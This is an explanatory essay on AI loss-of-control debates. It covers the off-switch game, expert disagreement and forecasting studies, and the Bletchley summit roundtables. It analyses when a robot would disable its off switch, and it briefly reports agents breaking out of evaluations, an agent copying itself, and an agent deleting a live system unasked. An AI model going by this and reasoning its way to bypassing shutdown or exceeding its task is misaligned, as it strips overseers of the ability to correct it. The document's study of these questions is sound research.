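Gans also asks why a superintelligent machine would bother to fight us when there are far more resources off the Earth than on it. Tegmark's answer to this was that people have driven species to extinction by clearing forests for money, without any quarrel with them. Gans allows that the machine might use "some other control mechanisms" on us and that we probably would not notice, a scenario that is reassuring about extinction but still involves a loss of control.

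### The off-switch game

In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a machine would have reason to let them. Some people had argued that no AI system would resist being turned off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, while Omohundro had argued that almost any goal would lead a system to resist. The off-switch game was Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' attempt to replace these informal arguments with a model.

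The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- **Act:** do something at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- **Defer:** propose the act and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- **Stop:** switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The human knows whether the act would be good for her, though she could not have written out all her preferences in advance.

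Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot leaves its off switch alone and defers to her, and she never makes mistakes, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by 4 when it defers, even without a rule about off switches, because her decision carries information about whether the act is good.

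Now suppose she judges correctly only with probability q, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only when q is greater than 0.6.

| Chance that the human judges correctly | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

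The threshold equals the robot's own confidence that the act is good. Call that confidence p, suppose it is at least one half, and let q be the probability that the human is right. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p + q − 1), so deferring is better exactly when q is greater than p. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only to a human who is more likely to be right than it is. If the robot is 99% confident, the human must be right more than 99% of the time.

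When the robot is certain that its act is good, p is 1. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10q, so any chance of human error is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is the best choice only when she is perfectly rational. If the act is really worth −10 but the robot is sure it is worth +10, it makes the same calculation and bypasses the human who could have stopped it.

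Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed q, because the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an act worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. In the example above, her accuracy falls to 60% when β is about 25. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

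Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an act as its value to her increases, E[π′(U)] is the average of that rate over the robot's belief, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend closely on how good the act is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better to act or to switch itself off. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool.

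Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells robots would presumably feel some pressure to make them less uncertain.

The game partly supports both sides of the Toronto debate. It supports LeCun's belief that good design can remove the incentive to resist. It also supports Bengio, because a robot that treats its objective as certain has that incentive whenever people make mistakes, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

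But the model assumes away much of premise 2. The robot is already trying to do what is best for the human and is unsure only about what that is. The game does not explain how to train such a robot. If the robot's goal were just to fetch coffee, it would learn nothing from the human's decision about how to do that better, and it would have the usual reason to disable the switch.

The model also leaves out time. The robot makes a single decision, and the human is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide. Even without other sources, a robot that learned from each decision would become more confident, and p would rise towards 1. This would be harmless if the robot had learned the right lesson, but a robot confident of something false would be very hard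 to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result about uncertainty when the human's rationality is limited, and leaves repeated interaction for later work. The robot in the original game also cannot deceive the human, because it does what it said it would if the human allows the act.

So there is good reason to accept premise 3 for capable systems that pursue a fixed goal. Nobody has yet shown that developers can train a very capable system to be uncertain in the right way, or that it would stay uncertain.

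### Premise 4: no second try

LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem", which anticipated the later view of AI as a "normal technology". Nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, he told The Hub, but engineers later put enormous effort into them, and people now fly without worrying. He expected AI to follow the same course. Developers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and make them smarter step by step, rather than switch on a machine one day and find it superintelligent. In the podcast interview he proposed starting with a system as smart as a cat and adding guardrails along the way.

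The comparison with turbojets assumes that AI failures will be survivable in the way plane crashes are, with engineers left to study the wreckage. Premise 4 casts doubt on that assumption. Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who objects that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but would get no second chance after an existential one. Their statistical analysis found that experts disagree about existential risk mostly over forecasts and causes.

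Gradual progress would still help a good deal if people noticed early failures and those failures resembled later ones. Bengio agrees that slow growth in AI's abilities would give society a chance to adapt, but he doubts that the growth will be slow. Events since the debate give some support to both men. The agents that broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026 did not cause a permanent loss of control, so developers had a chance to learn from the failures, as LeCun had said they would.

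LeCun also expected AI systems to defend us against other AI systems. When the interviewer for The Hub asked about bad actors, he replied that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have more powerful AI. Social media companies already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda. In the podcast interview, he applied the idea to rogue systems and suggested that a personal AI assistant could block manipulation as a filter blocks spam. He added that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one would keep a decisive lead.

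This is a better reply to misuse than to loss of control. If a criminal has an obedient AI system and the police have a stronger one, the police will probably win. But if nobody knows how to make very capable systems obedient, the defenders can't rely on theirs either, particularly if developers trained both systems in the same way. Bengio thinks AI could help with defence, for example by detecting new pathogens, but says we would probably need safe and aligned AI first. He worries most about the first system to make a large leap, which for a time would have no equal to hold it back.

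Mitchell said that institutions and technologies give society "layers of complexity" that protect it from sudden shocks, and that a disaster would have to get through all of them. Her confidence therefore did not depend on AI being friendly. Bengio replies that people developed those defences against other people, and that it is unclear how well they would hold against something more intelligent. He adds that a dangerous system might be difficult to unplug because it might gain power too quickly or quietly for anyone to react, it might have copied itself, or some people might depend on its services and fight to keep it running. None of these obstacles is certain, and not all would apply to every system. But the retailer's agent in the invented incident had already copied itself, and it was easy to stop only because one telephone call was enough.

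The four premises leave out whether people would build very capable AI that they couldn't make safe. LeCun's remaining reply is that "we're just not going to build it". He gave the examples of nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s, which looked promising until people decided they were too dangerous. Bengio answers that people may not realise a system is unsafe, or may take the risk anyway. In 1945 physicists tested the first atomic bomb despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark blamed commercial pressure. Researchers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to write code, and companies had done both. Nuclear-powered cars were comparatively easy to give up because they never had a hundred million users, as ChatGPT did within months.

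Tegmark's point about competition also supports an argument for passive loss of control, which doesn't depend on premise 2 or 3. If companies, armies and governments run by AI outcompete those run by people, then people could lose control even of systems that obey every instruction. Guardrails and the absence of drives would not prevent this. Mitchell answered that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future to replace people in every part of life. Her answer depends on premise 1, where her case has weakened most.

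### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Bengio proposed a poll that makes it easier to see where people differ. It asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change much:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately instruct it to do something catastrophic.
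- **C:** if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is correct only if B and C are independent, which they may not be. Bengio's definition of "catastrophe" is broader than the Toronto motion's because it includes severe damage to democracy and human rights.

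With invented figures of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.8 for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. Without deliberate misuse, P(B) is 0 and the risk falls to 2%, so most of the total in this example comes from misuse rather than loss of control.

A sceptic who shares Mitchell's doubts about AI's abilities might lower P(A) to 0.01 without changing the other probabilities, which gives 0.12%. A sceptic who shares LeCun's faith in countermeasures might keep P(A) at 0.5 but raise P(D) to 0.99, which gives 0.3%. Both could reasonably call the risk small and vote against the motion. If someone then built affordable superhuman AI, P(A) would become 1. The first sceptic's estimate would rise a hundredfold to 12%, while the second's would only double, to 0.6%. The second sceptic would change their mind only if shown that the countermeasures do not work.

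## The 2023 forecasting experiment with sceptical and worried experts

In April and May 2023, shortly before the Toronto debate, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out what would change each other's minds. This adversarial collaboration grew out of an earlier, failed attempt at persuasion.

The earlier attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones no more than two years ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Participants had an incentive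 to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

The two groups disagreed much less about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters were further off. This single result is weak evidence about which group is right on extinction.

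Readers of the results explained the stalemate in different ways. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that few of the experts knew machine learning well, or that the discussion had dwindled. The institute designed the 2023 experiment partly to test these complaints.

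### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the two groups "skeptics" and "concerned". The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

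The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on the importance of AI. Over the next eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum and paired off for video calls. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each summarised the other's view and then looked for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An event counted if it wiped out humanity, or if it kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much narrower than loss of control. An AI takeover that left ten million people alive and the world economy above $1 trillion a year would not count, though few people would say that humans were still in charge. Rosenberg explained in an online comment (*All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*) that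 his team had wanted a broader definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether something like an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

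The last row shows that the groups were not just arguing about whether a few survivors would hold out somewhere remote.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but mostly not because the sceptics persuaded them. Three said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, which the study did not count as a catastrophe. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

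Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, both sides listed the best arguments for each position, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and concerned participants could explain the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. But the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, so anyone who blames the disagreement on a lack of exposure to the arguments needs to say how much exposure would be enough.

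### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The forecasters spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each one they estimated P(C), the probability that the event would happen, and P(U|C), the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the two conditional forecasts have to average out to the forecaster's original one:

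P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

A good crux is an event that is reasonably likely and that would move the forecast a long way. The study combines the two in a "value of information", which is the size of each possible move weighted by its probability. It measures size on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If a forecast moves from p to r, the size of the move is

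r × log₁₀(r ÷ p) + (1 − r) × log₁₀[(1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)]

Alice's rise to 28% has a size of 0.0080 and her fall to 15.7% a size of 0.0027, so the value of her crux is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The maximum possible value is 0.217, which is the value of an oracle who told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Her crux has about 2% of that value, a small share but similar to that of the best cruxes the concerned group found. When the researchers took each person's best question, the median was 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

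The arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect new evidence to raise their forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of moving to 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether its own allies would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to copy other people's views.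 Even so, each group mainly trusted people like themselves to recognise such evidence.

Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release and, more surprisingly, whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence, which is central to the argument for concern. One concerned participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce to justify changing a forecast. A sceptic thought they would only mean that people would not trust AI to act as an agent. These were ten-minute forecasts, but they suggest that more laboratory demonstrations of the same kind would change few minds.

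### The best crux, with its figures

The question that most reduced disagreement between the groups was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The agents that broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026 are relevant to this question, which is still open.

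For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the best available crux was one of two nearly identical versions of this question. The study works through the pair for whom the question's effect was in the middle of the range, under the aliases Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
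| Chance that the answer is yes | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To find the expected gap after 2030, one needs a single probability that the answer is yes, and Blake and Yael disagree about that too. The study takes the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's 15% corresponds to odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% to odds of 0.460. The square root of 0.176 × 0.460 is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of 0.285 ÷ 1.285, or 22.2%. The expected gap is then

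0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

That is about 1 point less than the initial gap of 22.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale and then took that percentage off 22.7. By either calculation, learning the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would close about a twentieth of the gap.

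It would bring Blake and Yael closer together only if the answer is no. A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The median sceptic would react more than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of a yes. The concerned group was split about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would bring the danger closer, while others thought it would show that testing had worked and caught the problem in time. The group's median after a yes was 25%, the same as before.

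These conditional forecasts are also shaky. One question asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without any such disaster. They had said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of attention from policymakers. People may not know what would change their minds, in which case the true cruxes could be better or worse than the study found.

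### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were closer when the institute asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. These sceptics therefore did not share Mitchell's doubts about whether AI would become so capable, at least over the whole century.

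Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of three bad outcomes: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures for the periods don't add up exactly to the total. The concerned group expected most of the danger to come soon and little to come later, whereas the sceptics spread it over the coming centuries.

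This agreement is limited, because the list of outcomes covers misuse and misery as well as extinction, so two people can both say 30% while fearing different things. Nor does anyone have a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. The separate forecasts for extinction by 2100 show that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would intentionally cause extinction than about whether people would cause it by misusing AI. For extinction through human misuse, the median was 0.5% in the worried group and 0.03% in the sceptical group, a factor of about 17. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600.

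Participants estimated the year in which AI would overtake people as the main influence on the future, which was the study's closest question to loss of control itself. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics expected this to happen long after AI had overtaken people at most mental work. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind, and that societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI or find it too expensive. Some participants said they would not necessarily mind AI taking over in this sense.

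### Default success and default failure

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the difference well. Sceptics list the things that would all have to happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Four such steps with a 30% chance each give a risk of 0.8%. The concerned group lists the things that would all have to happen for humanity to survive. Three such steps with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance of survival, and so a risk of 49% (the numbers in both examples are invented). Both sides multiply correctly but take different outcomes as the default, and a forecasting question about 2030 is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

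The two groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments have a poor record. Concerned participants replied that past rates of change can't be used to predict the effects of something as new as AI, and that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

A single percentage may also hide differences in how experts treat what they don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die that has a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers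 and a worried expert who counts everything not yet ruled out could therefore give very different numbers on the same evidence. Many participants in both groups stressed how speculative their forecasts were.

The gap may matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics called their own figures worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

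The institute has since set up a larger standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. A later round of questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Like the 2023 question, this one counts deaths, so it would miss a loss of control that killed few people.

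### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Even if the 11 sceptics knew the arguments, other AI researchers may not. Earlier large surveys of researchers don't show whether they do, because the questions were mostly about what people expected and when. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, summarises these surveys. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) For the largest, the AI Impacts project questioned thousands of authors from a major machine-learning conference, and roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. In a 2022 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median predicted date for human-level AI was 2060. Field warns that such results may go out of date within a few years.

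Field's own survey asked about the reasons for experts' views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the same conference, and 111 (10%) took part. They said how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field concluded that experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a "controllable tool". People in this camp tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can switch AI off if it misbehaves. The other camp sees AI as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

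The evidence for two camps is that these answers correlate. They would also correlate if experts were spread evenly between two extremes, so "outlooks" is a safer word than "camps".

About 35% of respondents agreed with the statement closest to the subject of control, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. The safety researchers' average probably comes from very few people. All nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7), which suggests that only seven answered. Most of the survey's safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

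People who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

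The survey doesn't show that unfamiliarity with AI safety makes people sceptical. The 15% amounts to about four people, since only 23% of respondents knew the term. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of them make a career of it. If not knowing a field's vocabulary were enough to discredit someone's opinion, it would also discredit the opinions of the worried respondents, who knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

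One part of the survey could have tested causation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose a little afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects. A few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. The 2023 collaboration was a far stronger treatment, though it had no control group. Its sceptics learned the concepts and could explain them, but their median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

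Some researchers may still be unconcerned out of ignorance. But about half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most did not know the technical term for the idea, so not knowing the term is a poor measure of what people have thought about.

### Mapping the arguments by machine

Koçak, Puranam and Truong used a different method, which didn't require the experts' cooperation. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and produced a final version.

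The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing those in which both conclusions came from the same speaker. The models then checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair, and classified 82% of the pairs as conflicting.

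For each conflicting pair, the models looked for the clashing premises and tried to separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared the result with the pattern expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
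|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The percentages describe the 7,477 pairs in which the models could identify a specific disagreement. Speakers used many facts in their arguments but mostly disagreed about causes and what will happen. The method can detect disputes about values, which made up a third of the disagreements about AI companionship.

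LeCun and Yampolskiy show how this works. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, of which three were roots:

- **A forecast:** whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **A causal claim:** whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones and so make failures recoverable.
- **A fact:** whether the historical pattern in which people find countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance.

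The other four clashes all depended on the forecast, including the one between LeCun's comparison of AI with turbojets and Yampolskiy's comparison of permanently safe AI with a perpetual motion machine. Tracing them to the forecast is a useful simplification, and it suggests that evidence about the speed of progress would help resolve them more than further analogies would.

This example also shows how much judgement the coding involves. A dispute about whether an old pattern will hold for a new kind of risk could be coded as a disagreement about a forecast just as well as one about a fact. More importantly, the two conclusions may be compatible. In the models' summary, LeCun holds that the risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy holds that control is effectively unsolvable because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone could think both that AI is manageable in the way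 aviation is and that no such guarantee is possible. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how high a standard "control" sets, which is a matter of definition. If the models often treated a word as having the same meaning for two speakers who used it differently, they would have undercounted disputes about definitions.

The human checks did not cover how the models classified disagreements. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But the models had also written the summaries, so the students could not catch anything the models had left out of an interview. An earlier round of checking had used the same 30 summaries, which makes the improved result a little less impressive. Across the whole collection, about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that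 the speaker had never stated and the models had filled in. Values were the type of premise most often left unstated.

Another limitation is that one host chose the podcast's guests, many of them technologists and entrepreneurs, and steered the conversations. The 9,182 pairs also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they recombine only 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues account for this in their margins of error and still find the excess of causal and forecast disagreements.

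The institute's collaboration only partly confirms that the dispute is not a moral one, though Koçak and colleagues cite it as independent confirmation. Participants gave probabilities, and two people with opposite values can give the same probability, so a moral disagreement was unlikely to appear in the results. Rosenberg and colleagues did find an underlying disagreement about which kinds of evidence to trust, but the podcast study has no category for that. When the models identified a dispute about whether some method gives good grounds for belief, Koçak and colleagues counted it under values, and they acknowledge that their scheme can't distinguish it from a dispute about what is desirable.

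## The 2023 Bletchley Park roundtables and the summits that followed

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, attended by about 150 people, including ministers, company heads, academics and leaders of non-profit groups. The hosts wanted a description of the risks that governments as different as China's and America's could sign, whereas the forecasting experiment earlier that year had looked for why experts disagree.

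On the first day the participants split into eight roundtables. Four each discussed one risk, and the other four discussed what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government published notes on all eight the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The hosts went over the points with each chair, but the notes don't record who held each view or how many people shared it.

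| Roundtable | Chair | Current systems | Future systems | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Make attacks slightly easier for unskilled people | Very likely to be more capable and easier for bad actors to get | Government action as well as company safeguards, especially on testing |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Far beyond what many people predicted | Very likely to go on surprising us | Rigorous testing in secure conditions, and care with open models, which nobody can withdraw |
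| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Relatively easy to control, with no existential risk | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat | Testing, research, keeping some decisions from AI, and perhaps a pause |
| Harm to society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | An "existential threat" to democracy, rights and equality | No separate forecast | Better use of existing rules, better evaluations, and a say for citizens |

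Only Teo's group mentioned a pause, although it found current AI fairly easy to control. These views are consistent, since a pause is most useful before the danger arrives. The pause would cover "some aspects" of frontier development, so that people could enjoy existing systems while safety research caught up. The group added that such measures would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round them.

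The group also touched on passive loss of control when it warned against overreliance on AI and said that some decisions should not go to an AI system at all. Michael Frank wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that delegates had "resolved to define" a set of such decisions. The host's summary records only the opinion that such decisions exist, so Frank was already treating it as an agreement.

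### Three reasons why control was easy

Teo's group gave three reasons why people could control the AI systems of 2023. The systems needed human prompting, they generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and they had limited ability to act in the world. These are all limits on what the systems could do, and a badly misaligned system with the same limits would have been just as easy to control. The three reasons are therefore reassuring only while systems remain this weak. The group seems to have understood this, because it expected future models to improve in all three respects.

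Of the reasons given, the need for human prompting has held up best. People still give AI agents their tasks in late 2026, but one instruction can now set off a long series of decisions that nobody reviews. The engineers at AWS asked their agent to fix a bug, and it deleted the live system without being asked to.

The point about planning no longer holds. Agents carry out long software tasks with little help, and the ones that broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026 presumably had to combine several steps to reach real systems outside. Agents also have ways to act, because companies give them passwords, money to spend and access to the systems that run a business.

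The group's argument no longer supports its conclusion, but these incidents don't show that current AI is hard to control. People restored the AWS service within a day, and the breakouts did not end in a permanent loss of control. Anyone who thinks that today's agents are easy to control now has to show that safeguards, monitoring and the ability to switch agents off work.

Looking further ahead, Teo's group was unsure whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. It also found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Almost anyone could accept this wording. A forecaster can't rule out the threat whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 25%, and a minister who feared only bioterrorism could agree because the sentence includes misuse.

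### Two uses of "existential"

Two of the summaries probably use "existential" in different senses, though taken literally they contradict each other. Teo's group held that current models "do not present an existential risk", probably meaning a risk to humanity's survival. Schaake's group held that the risks from known frontier AI are an "existential threat" to democracy, equality, people's rights and fair treatment, which probably refers to the survival of institutions and rights. Both could be right, but counting the roundtables that found an existential threat would combine answers to different questions.

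The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) changed the "existential threat" to democracy to an "urgent threat", and reported it as something participants had suggested. It also reported that participants had recognised three of the four roundtable subjects, misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability, as "particularly pressing". The fourth, harm to society, was discussed but did not receive that label, though participants noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are not mutually exclusive.

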